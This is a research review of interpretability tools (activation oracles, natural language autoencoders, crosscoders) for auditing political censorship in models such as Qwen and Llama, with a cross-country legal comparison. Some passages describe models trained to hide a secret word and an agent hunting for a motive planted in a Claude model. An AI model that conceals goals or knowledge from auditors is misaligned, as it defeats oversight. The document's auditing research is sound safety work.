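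Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that Jakkli's team underestimated the oracles because Qwen-based ones tend to answer "No" to everything. When asked to detect answers that a model had changed to please its user, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than guessing. Comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" instead gave an AUC of 0.83. Jakkli's team had reported an AUC of 0.60 on a similar task, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

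Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles, using activations from several layers and questions that are hard to answer from nearby text. These oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight attempts agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but left only 19.4 percent of cases with an answer. It would not help with questions about Tiananmen, because an oracle whose training covered the history would give the same answer each time, whatever the activation contained.

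### When the reader learns not to read

An oracle can also fail to report what an activation contains. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and then trained oracles on those copies. An oracle trained on a model hiding "moon" became much worse at finding "moon". The table shows how often the oracles identified the hidden word in models that hinted at it but avoided saying it.

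| The oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse when asked for the word, and all the oracles read these models less well. A probe could still find the word inside an oracle that did not name it, so the information had reached the oracle but did not appear in its answer. A likely reason is that traces of the word were present throughout the oracle's training, so mentioning it would not have helped the oracle tell one activation from another.

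An oracle for a censored Qwen model would normally be a copy of that model, trained on its activations. The copy might keep the model's censorship habits and describe a massacre as "political turmoil", even if the activation contained more information. The results on Falun Gong and Tiananmen suggest that oracle training weakens these habits, but nobody has measured how much of them remains.

A blind spot like the one for "moon" seems less likely for a single event such as Tiananmen, which would come up in only a few of the training texts. A permanent tendency to be positive about China would be more like the hidden word, since it could leave a trace in a large share of the activations. To check for blind spots, an auditor could train a second oracle on a copy of the model without its refusals and look for cases where the two oracles disagree. The auditor could also teach the censored model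 a harmless secret and see whether the oracle finds it.

### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the audited model. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and produces an activation ĥ. If ĥ is close to h, the paragraphs must have carried much of the information in h. The researchers measure this as

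share of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

where m is the average activation and |h − ĥ|² is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from m, and the rebuilt ones at 0.15 from their originals, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always produced m would score zero.

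Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises passages of text that break off at a random point. The verbaliser learns to write the summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The score reaches 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that gave the best reconstructions more likely, and the reconstructor keeps learning from them. The score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty on large changes to the verbaliser helps keep the text readable.

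The auditor does not have to ask a question, so no question can suggest the answer. This helped Anthropic's researchers when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and often before the conversation gave a plausible reason for it. That led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They would probably not have thought to ask an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

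The researchers also had an AI agent investigate a Claude model with a planted hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3 percent without one. In both cases, it had no access to the data used to implant the motive. However, the autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, which had already been trained on the planted documents, so its descriptions may have come partly from that training, as with the oracles.

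### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Training rewards a description for rebuilding the activation, whether or not its claims are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries Claude had deliberately made false. Their reconstruction scores were nearly the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. When Claude Opus 4.8 checked their claims against the text, the first averaged 7.6 percent for truth and the second 0.7 percent.

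One possible explanation is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last few words correctly, and those words matter most for rebuilding the activation. The experiment used a small, older model and little training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was more reliable, but only 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme and 24 percent of its claims about details were true. A censorship auditor needs the details most, because the question already gives the theme, such as protests in Beijing in 1989, while the model withholds details such as the number of deaths or the date of an execution.

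In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether an autoencoder can at least help decide between two descriptions of an activation. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn each description into an activation and compared the results with the real one. The autoencoder's own description gave a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer match than a copy of itself with one false claim inserted only 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

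If this holds for Tiananmen, a description could reliably identify the subject but might not settle whether the model represents soldiers firing on the crowd or clearing the square peacefully. Denamganaï tested one autoencoder, and only with claims that the conversation could confirm or refute. Claims about what a model secretly represents may be even harder to get right.

### Hidden knowledge in Qwen3-8B

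Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the most encouraging results for a Chinese model. In November they tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations contain information that the model fails to report when asked. They tested three properties of texts: the author's age group (three options), a book's historical period (three options), and the author's native language (nine options). They asked Qwen for each property in 32 different wordings, giving it either the text itself or only descriptions of four to eight activations taken from random points in the text.

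For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. Paraphrasing cannot easily explain this, because a paraphrase of a few passages should be less useful than the whole text. The activations evidently contained information that Qwen did not use when answering directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the auditor could have learned the same things about the author by using a stronger model, but would not have learned that Qwen's activations contained them.

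Qwen probably fails to state an author's native language because nobody trained it to. In contrast, post-training has taught the model to avoid censored facts, and the verbaliser starts with the same training. The result therefore makes it plausible that an autoencoder could bring out suppressed knowledge, but does not show that it would.

Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test that comes closer to distinguishing a false belief from a concealed truth. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong option, and a judge model had to decide from a description of Qwen's activations whether the mark had caused its error. The descriptions became more useful for this early in training, but longer training and a better design did not improve them further. The activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have answered without the mark. If so, a description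 might also fail to reveal whether Qwen would have described the massacre if post-training had not taught it otherwise.

The improved design, which reads many layers and earlier parts of the text, did better on most of the other tests. A short final training stage that rewarded true claims also made the descriptions more accurate. Longer training improved reconstruction but made the descriptions less informative about a book's period.

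### No test on political censorship yet

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) set out Anthropic's view of such tools in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the team sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect activations directly. It considers translating activations into text workable, but not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In May, Anthropic had also described its autoencoders as too expensive for large-scale monitoring during a model's training. These reservations are more persuasive because Anthropic developed the autoencoders and has an interest in their success.

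As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used a natural language autoencoder to examine political censorship. The closest work is the October 2026 test of false answers by Hollinsworth and colleagues, who used probes. They discarded every answer that their judge model classed as a refusal, so their results do not cover the cases where a description might be most useful because the model writes the least.

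Anthropic has published its training code and trained autoencoders for several open models, so auditors have access to the tools. The code includes settings for Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the official line in nearly all of Frank's Chinese-language tests. A convincing experiment would keep the text fixed and change only the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with secret words, by applying one verbaliser to several altered copies of a model that all receive the same message. An auditor could put the same question about Tiananmen to a censored Qwen and to a copy retrained to answer openly, then compare the descriptions at the same tokens of the question. A consistent difference would be hard to attribute to paraphrasing or to the verbaliser's own knowledge, because both would be the same in the two runs.

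The auditor could then test whether what the description mentions affects the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description of Claude's activation partway through a rhyme. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then dropped the rabbit rhyme about half the time, most often ending on "mouse" or "house" instead. If a description of Qwen's activation mentioned an official account, the auditor could replace that account with a factual one, steer Qwen with the difference, and see whether its answer changed.

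## Comparing models from different countries

A censored answer from a Chinese model is stronger evidence of state-mandated censorship if models from other countries answer the same question freely. Likewise, an internal feature that every model shares is unlikely to reflect one country's rules. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for internal differences between Chinese and American models. They found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls how closely answers follow the Chinese government's line, and one in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model praise the United States. The two features work differently, and finding them does not show that either government asked for them. There is much less evidence about models from other countries, and most of it comes from their answers rather than their internals.

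### Two models, two sets of coordinates

An auditor cannot compare directions from two models as they stand, because each model develops its own coordinates during training. Suppose two tiny models have activations of only two numbers, and both have a direction for China. One might store it as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1). The cosine between these is zero, as if the directions were unrelated, although both represent China. Real models may also have different numbers of coordinates. A DeepSeek model in this study has 4,096, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880. Frank ran into the problem of differing coordinates when Qwen's political direction had almost no effect on GLM-4.

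A crosscoder gets round this by learning one list of features with two directions for each, one per model. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a single model's activation from a few directions. When models A and B read the same text, the crosscoder rebuilds both activations using the same strengths:

h(A) ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₙaₙ

h(B) ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + fₙbₙ

Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature, and a₁ and b₁ are its directions in the two models. In the example, "China" would be one feature with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The crosscoder learns to pair the two directions because both are active on the same passages.

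To find features that belong to only one model, researchers have usually compared the lengths of the two directions:

share of model A = |a| / (|a| + |b|)

Lengths of 3 and 1 give 0.75. A value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to A. The crosscoder tends to learn shared features because they reduce the error for both models, while a feature specific to one model reduces it only for that model. This makes model-specific features harder to find. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, even the most one-sided features kept some connection to the other model.

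### Three sets of features

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the list in advance. Of the 131,072 features in their main crosscoder, about 6,550 can be used only for Llama, the same number only for Qwen, and the remaining 90 percent for both. Training minimises this quantity over all the examples:

loss = |h(A) − rebuilt h(A)|² + |h(B) − rebuilt h(B)|² + 0.03 × (revival term)

The crosscoder rebuilds h(A) using only A's own features and the shared ones, and rebuilds h(B) using only B's own features and the shared ones. An error in rebuilding Llama's activation therefore never changes a Qwen-only feature. The revival term trains features that have stopped being active to reconstruct what the other features miss. For each pair of activations, the crosscoder keeps about 200 of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

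The full procedure has five steps:

1. **Match the text.** One model may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". A program joins tokens until the text agrees, then takes the activation at the last token of each group. In a test it aligned 992 of 1,000 passages.
2. **Train the crosscoder.** It learns from 100 million matched pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Half the text comes from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. One run took about a day on a single graphics processor.
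3. **Label the features.** Claude Opus 4.1 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most and writes a short description. A judge model then gets the description, those ten passages and ten random ones, and has to pick out the ones that match. A feature counts as interpretable if at least 80 percent of the choices are right.
4. **Pick out the important ones.** Claude flags any feature whose description suggests harmful behaviour, with censorship among the listed examples. This reduced 5,129 active and interpretable Qwen-only features to 251, and 4,133 Llama-only features to 351.
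5. **Steer the model.** The researchers amplify or suppress the most promising features. A strength of 1 equals the highest value a feature reached in the training text.

They also checked whether the shared features matched between Llama and Qwen. They found directions for flattery, malice and fabrication in Llama without using the crosscoder. To translate each direction, they took the ten shared features closest to it in Llama and averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving closer matches more weight. When steered with the translated flattery direction, Qwen flattered the user much as Llama had. The published evidence gives examples but no counts. Still, an auditor could translate Qwen's political direction in the same way and try it in GLM-4 again.

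### Turning the features up and down

Jiralerspong and Bricken call the main political feature in Qwen "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. When they asked the unsteered model about the significance of 4 June 1989, it responded that it could not provide information on the topic. With the feature steered at a strength of −1.5, its response described largely peaceful protests, the use of the military, and reports of human rights abuses and civilian casualties. At +2, its response was that the government's actions had aimed at social stability and national unity.

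A strength of −1.5 subtracts more than the feature's highest value in the training text, so it probably reverses the signal, as Frank's ablations did. Smaller changes also had an effect. Qwen normally gave the official line when asked about democracy in Hong Kong, but at −0.5 it mentioned that the authorities had used the National Security Law to prosecute critics and journalists. The unsteered model also falsely claimed that no country officially recognises Taiwan as a sovereign state. At −0.5, it correctly said that recognition was not universal.

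The researchers varied the feature's strength from −4 to +4, and Claude rated the model's answers to 30 questions. The average alignment rating rose when they amplified the feature and fell when they suppressed it, while the text stayed coherent. The feature had almost no effect on Llama. But the rating scale mixes two kinds of censorship, giving 1 for open discussion, 3 for a refusal and 5 for obvious propaganda. A model that was candid half the time and wrote propaganda the other half would average 3, the same as one that always refused, so the averages don't show how much of the change came from fewer refusals and how much from less slant.

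In a second comparison, between DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a similar feature in the DeepSeek model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post about the study, says this confirms that the method finds similar behaviour across models. But DeepSeek built its model on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so the feature may have the same source in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. A model DeepSeek trained from scratch would be a better test.

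In Llama, amplifying the "American exceptionalism" feature changed the tone of the answers. When asked which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement, the unsteered model suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the feature amplified at +0.5, the model put the United States first for economic power, military power, innovation, human rights and cultural influence. Suppressing the feature produced no results the researchers could interpret.

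They also found narrower Qwen features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. When they asked Qwen "What's on your mind?" and strongly amplified the Taiwan feature, it wrote, "I am the only legitimate government of China." This is weaker evidence than it looks, because strong amplification can make a model talk about almost any subject, whatever it would normally write. For example, amplifying a feature for floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort. The same caution applies to a test in which Llama described the United States when asked to describe China, India or Italy, since the researchers had to amplify the feature to between four and ten times its highest natural value to get this result.

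### What counts as exclusive

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five crosscoders with divided lists on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5 percent of the features for each model and differed only in their random starting values. The other two reserved 3 percent and 1 percent.

| Feature | Found in | Runs out of five |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Qwen | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 |
| Chinese lending abroad | Qwen | 3 |
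| Hong Kong | Qwen | 2 |
| Taiwan | Qwen | 2 |
| Falun Gong | Qwen | 1 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Qwen | 1 |
| South China Sea | Qwen | 1 |

A standard crosscoder also found a version of the CCP feature, but not the American one. The Falun Gong and COVID-19 features did not steer the model consistently, so they may activate on a subject without affecting Qwen's answers about it.

The count of five out of five is generous, because the automatic labels differ from run to run. One run's feature responds to authoritarian governments and censorship, particularly under communist regimes, and another's responds to the governments of China and North Korea. A feature that responds to authoritarian governments in general doesn't necessarily represent alignment with one party. Repeating the comparison on the same two models shows that the method is fairly stable, but it doesn't show whether other Chinese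 models have the feature.

To check that a feature belonged to one model, the researchers tried to copy it into the other. They fitted a formula, independent of the crosscoder, that converts activations from one model to the other:

h(B) ≈ W·h(A) + c

W is a table of numbers and c is a constant vector. The researchers converted the feature's direction with this formula, steered each model with its own version, and had Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Every political feature that clearly steered the models scored 5, the maximum.

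A score of 5 can also mean that the conversion failed. A direction is a difference between activations, and the constant disappears when one activation is subtracted from another:

(W·h₂ + c) − (W·h₁ + c) = W·(h₂ − h₁)

The paper's formula nevertheless adds the constant to the converted direction, which would mix the same vector into every feature. This error could explain why, in the published examples, Llama features for floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language all made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Very strong steering might have done that anyway.

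The maximum score of 5 is not unusual either. A random sample of features with that score includes ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years, dowries and the Django web framework in Qwen. Both models surely have information about all of these. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise say that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no simple counterpart in Llama, but that this doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept.

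Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the supposedly exclusive features reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour. Of the 251 flagged Qwen features, 60 concern violence, 51 hacking and 46 sexual content. Llama's list contains features for the same subjects, and the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. This is partly because the design reserves thousands of features for each model, whether or not the models differ in that many ways. In simulated data with known answers, the divided crosscoder found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard one did, but it usually produced more false alarms. They therefore recommend using it for screening, followed by steering and other tests.

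The evidence for the political features is stronger than for the rest. Features for violence and hacking were duplicated across the two models, but the researchers found no Llama-only feature for the Chinese government's narratives and no Qwen-only feature for American exceptionalism. According to the paper, earlier work by Rager and colleagues had led the researchers to expect the CCP feature, although Anthropic's post calls it the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary testing can miss. They had not expected the feature that controls GPT-OSS-20B's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

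### A refusal and a tone

Steering had different effects on Qwen's "CCP alignment" feature and Llama's "American exceptionalism" feature, despite their parallel names. Suppressing the Qwen feature changed the model's ordinary answers, so Qwen was using that feature, or something closely tied to it, when it refused. Suppressing the Llama feature had no noticeable effect because Llama's ordinary answers were already fairly balanced, with little patriotic content to remove. Steering can give Llama a patriotic tone, but Qwen withholds information without any steering.

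The name of the Qwen feature may also mislead. Claude labeled it as terms and phrases about Chinese human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists and religious groups. These are subjects the government wants models to avoid, not the government's own message. The researchers named the feature for its effect when they steered the model. A plausible explanation is that the feature detects a sensitive subject, and later layers then produce a refusal or the official line. If so, it may be largely the same as the political direction that Frank found in the same model. An auditor could check by calculating the cosine between the two at the same layer, because both use Qwen3-8B's coordinates.

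GPT-OSS-20B's copyright feature is a closer American counterpart to the Qwen one. Suppressing it made the model try to write the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", though it mostly invented them. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Copyright is law, so a government's rules may be the reason for a refusal here too. But the feature would look the same whether OpenAI was obeying the law, trying to avoid lawsuits or following a policy of its own.

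Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the political features came from. Anthropic notes that developers could have trained the behaviour deliberately, or that it could have emerged by accident from the training data. Llama's tendency to praise the United States could come simply from the large amount of American writing on the web.

### Refusals about political figures

The widest comparison of countries uses only the models' answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compares how 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel describe 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists, military figures and political scientists. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by a name, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. About 3.3 percent of the 156,486 answers were refusals.

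The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused far more often in Russian than in most other languages, and most often about people born in Russia. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT only suggested looking at search results. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about people born in China than about people born elsewhere, but both refused most often in Arabic. Baidu's model showed no such pattern in its refusals. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

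Domestic political pressure would likely concentrate a model's refusals on its developer's own country, but Gemini's results show that this pattern can also arise without any known censorship law. A company may want to keep its chatbot out of domestic politics.

Noels and colleagues also sorted the refusals by how they reached the user. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned error messages. GigaChat, YandexGPT and occasionally Baidu's model returned the same prewritten text to many different questions. Both kinds of refusal suggest a filter in the service, outside the model. An internal audit of GigaChat might therefore find less censorship than its Russian users see. The remaining refusals varied in wording and probably came from the models themselves. They were most common in YandexGPT, Qwen and the French model Mistral.

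Some of the refusals are not censorship. One model said it did not know a person whose name the researchers had misspelled. Gemini asked whether the user meant Michael Collins the Irish revolutionary or the American astronaut, and the judge model counted that as a refusal. Errors like these matter because only about one answer in thirty is a refusal. The results for China also depend on only 57 people born there.

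Noels and colleagues also counted some omissions as censorship. If at least 80 percent of the models attributed a certain kind of crime to a person, for example, they counted a model that left it out as censoring. Baidu's model, YandexGPT and Anthropic's Claude omitted the most, but they also wrote shorter answers. Most of the models used to set the standard are Western, so omitting a fact that mainly Western writers emphasise could count against a Chinese or Russian model. For people born in China, at least 80 percent of the models agreed in only 9 of 57 cases, too few to support a comparison between countries.

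### Russia, the Gulf, India and the United States

China's rules explicitly cover generative AI and set tests for a model's raw output. In the other countries considered here, most rules that affect political answers are more general or apply more narrowly.

In Russia, laws passed in March 2022 punish people who "discredit" the armed forces or spread what the authorities consider false information about them. The laws give a Russian company an obvious reason to keep its chatbot from discussing the war in Ukraine, although they were not written for language models. Russia is also a promising place to study models' internal representations, because some Russian models have open weights. *GigaChat Family* (GigaChat team, 2025) describes three models released under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Each has 20 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active at a time.

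The three releases are a base model from before post-training and two post-trained versions. An auditor could therefore look for a refusal direction before and after post-training, as Reblitz-Richardson did with the American model OLMo-3. If a political refusal appeared only in the post-trained versions, the training text alone could not explain it. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

The team also reports that GigaChat's API includes a "censorship filter" for inappropriate content, but the paper does not list what the filter blocks. Noels and colleagues tested the larger GigaChat Max, whose weights are not public, so their results may not apply to the open versions.

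The United Arab Emirates' 2021 cybercrime law punishes people who spread false news online or contradict official announcements. Saudi Arabia's 2007 law bans online material that harms public order or religious values. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published the weights of its Falcon models, so outsiders can examine at least one family of models from the Gulf.

India's government issued an advisory in March 2024 after Google's Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that a minister considered unlawful. The advisory told platforms that their AI models must not threaten the integrity of elections. It also asked them to get permission before offering unreliable models to the public, but the government dropped that request two weeks later. The Indian company Sarvam AI has released open-weight models, including one built on a model from the French company Mistral.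 Any slant in that one could come from India or France, so an auditor would need to compare it with the Mistral model. Research on the internals of censored models has concentrated on Chinese models, with American ones for comparison, and little of it covers models from the Gulf or India.

The United States has a rule that mentions ideology directly. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It says that language models bought by federal agencies should be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they should not favour. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into their contracts. The order covers only government purchases, so a company can avoid it by not selling to the government. But a developer that uses the same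 model for the government and the public could spread the order's effects to all its users, as Chinese developers can with models they release abroad.

The order also directed the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring companies to disclose their model weights, and to let them show compliance with documents such as system prompts and test results. Agencies may therefore be unable to look for an ideological slant inside a model. The order cannot have caused the patriotic feature in Llama-3.1-8B, because Meta released that model a year earlier.

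Researchers have studied the internals of American models more than those of any other country except China. This research includes work on party politics by Tam and by Kim and colleagues, as well as *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether political content itself causes refusals. The paper uses LEACE, a method that changes activations as little as possible while making a chosen concept undetectable to any linear probe. To isolate the concept of politics, it compares 150 political prompts with 150 about other taboo subjects.

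Before the erasure, Llama-3.1-8B refused 63 percent of political prompts, more than any of the other six models in the study, including Qwen and a DeepSeek model. Afterwards it refused 15 percent. OLMo, a smaller American model, went from 21 to 9 percent. This suggests that Llama's refusals depended on recognising politics, but it is unclear how well the altered model worked. The refusal rate leaves out nonsensical answers, and Yadav and colleagues do not report how many there were after the erasure. A safety model they altered in the same way stopped working completely. They also did not erase an unrelated concept for comparison.

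### Changing only the country

A study that questions every model only about China cannot show how American or Russian models treat their own countries' sensitive subjects. Naseh and colleagues call a refusal by DeepSeek's R1 "local" if other models answer the same question. Their reference models included OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all American. If those models all avoided a subject because it is taboo in America, the test would class that as normal behaviour for the industry.

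One remedy is to ask about several countries. Yadav and colleagues took prompts on subjects sensitive in China and had a DeepSeek model write versions set in the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel. Across the seven models tested, most of them Western, refusals were most common for the Chinese and Russian versions and least common for the American and French ones. But a rewritten prompt may describe something that never happened in the new country, and the DeepSeek model could have softened some versions.

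In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on requests that differed only in the place: China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the place was China. This is better evidence of a political boundary than a high overall refusal rate, because a generally cautious model would refuse all three versions. The difference also appeared in open-weight models, but the gap in overall refusals between Chinese and American models depended on which models the researchers included. Liu and colleagues point out that models from different countries also differ in training data, design and safety training, so comparing them by origin cannot show that regulation caused the difference.

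A comparison across countries can correct for general caution and for subjects that every model finds difficult by subtracting twice:

home effect = (model A on its own country − model A on country B) − (model B on A's country − model B on its own country)

Suppose a Chinese model refuses 40 percent of questions about China and 10 percent of matching questions about Russia, while a Russian model refuses 15 percent of the questions about China and 35 percent of those about Russia. Subtracting the Russian model's gap from the Chinese model's gap gives (40 − 10) − (15 − 35) = 50 percentage points. If both models had the Chinese model's refusal rates, the result would be zero, because the questions about China would be harder for both. The result does not show which model produces the difference, so an auditor also needs a third model from a country with no stake in either subject.

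The questions should cover what each government tries to suppress. For China, researchers have used archives of deleted articles. Yadav and colleagues used a collection of tweets removed in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, either under the platform's own rules or at a government's request. An auditor would have to keep only the tweets removed at a government's request. The questions should also ask for the same kind of help for every country, since Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models react more strongly to requests that would help people organise than to political opinions.

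Auditors should test each model in its own country's main language as well as in a language common to all the models. An English-only test would have missed many of the Russian models' refusals. The crosscoder study used English steering questions and nearly all of its web text was in English, so it could have missed a feature that Qwen uses mainly in Chinese.

Auditors should also have the same kind of access to each model. If they compared a Chinese model's weights with an American company's website, the comparison would include only the filters that the American company adds to its website. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also keep the weights of their strongest models private, so auditors who compare internal representations may learn little about the models that most Americans use.

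The judge model is another source of imbalance. Claude labelled the crosscoder's features, chose which ones looked important and rated the steered answers. It rated Qwen's answers for agreement with a government but Llama's for belief in national superiority. It would be fairer to rate both for agreement with each government's official positions, and judges from more than one country could do the rating.

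Finally, two models are too few to represent two countries. Llama and Qwen differ in developer, training text and design as well as country of origin, and any of these differences could produce an exclusive feature. An auditor could take two unrelated Chinese models and two unrelated American ones and train a crosscoder on each of the six possible pairs. A feature that reflects country of origin should be exclusive to one model in all four mixed pairs, but not in either same-country pair. Each pair would take about a day to train, so this would be a modest extension of the existing study.

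## Whether a state is the cause

Internal methods can locate a refusal in a model's weights, but they can't show why the developer trained the model to refuse. To conclude that a state required the behaviour, an auditor also needs evidence about the model's training and the law. The combined evidence is strong for Chinese models that refuse to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen. It is weaker for slanted answers, which can come from state media in the training text, and weakest for the security flaws that Hirundo found in Qwen's code.

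### Four steps from an answer to a rule

The argument has four premises:

1. The model itself refuses or slants its answer, and no filter or hidden system prompt is responsible.
2. The behaviour singles out subjects that the state wants to control.
3. The developer put the behaviour there. It did not arrive with the training text or come from another model.
4. The developer did so because a rule required it.

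An auditor can largely settle the first premise by running the downloaded weights. A company's own caution is the main rival explanation for the second and fourth premises, and state media and inheritance from another model are rival explanations for the third. Even an auditor who is 90 percent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 66 percent sure of the conclusion (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

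Much of the evidence for the fourth premise comes from documents. China's Interim Measures and the accompanying standard set rules for companies to follow and tests to pass. Such tests date back to at least July 2024, when Axios reported that the authorities required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that a model should refuse. About half concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party, according to *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (Staunstrup, 2026).

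These requirements give a Chinese company a motive to censor its models, but they do not show that a rule caused a particular answer. Zhipu is subject to the same law, yet its GLM-4 answered most of Frank's Chinese questions accurately, and 01.AI's Yi refused almost none of them.

### A company's own caution

A company may train a model to avoid politics because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or harm to users. The place-swapping test by Liu and colleagues helps distinguish this general caution from a particular concern with China. The table shows how often the models refused the test's English-language requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity.

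| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (4 models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American (4 models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution cannot explain why the Chinese models refused 62 percentage points more often when the cities were Chinese. But the American models also had a gap of almost 23 points, and their developers have no evident duty to follow Chinese rules. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves

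(86.1 − 24.0) − (22.9 − 0.0) = 39.2 points,

which is a better estimate of what sets the Chinese models apart. It still does not show whether law, training text or something else is responsible.

Liu and colleagues also made a cruder comparison that would have been misleading. They matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful requests of other kinds. The Chinese models refused more often than the American models, by a margin that was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. But randomly reassigning the "Chinese" and "American" labels produced a difference at least that large 24 percent of the time, and the difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded.

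The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion (60 percent against 33 percent). They refused 54 percent of requests even when the aim was to organise support for the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism, so the refusals resemble the state's priorities more than a simple bias in its favour. The American models also refused requests to organise people more often, but the difference was about half as large.

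The Chinese models refused more than those priorities would suggest, however, including 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When asked to classify the requests, the three models that completed the task correctly classified 95 percent of the critical ones as involving no mobilisation, so the refusals were not caused by mistaking criticism for organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer may block too much because the regulator punishes it for blocking too little. In that case, both the law and the developer's caution would contribute to the refusals, and only those the rule requires would be state-mandated. An outsider cannot tell which ones those are without seeing the official test questions.

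The gap between Chinese and foreign settings was about 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. This result fits the law less well, because if developers were mainly trying to satisfy rules about Chinese users, we would expect the gap to be largest in Chinese. The models deflected, for example by pointing users to official channels, in 23 percent of Chinese answers and 2 percent of English ones. Counting deflections as refusals narrowed the difference between the languages but did not remove it.

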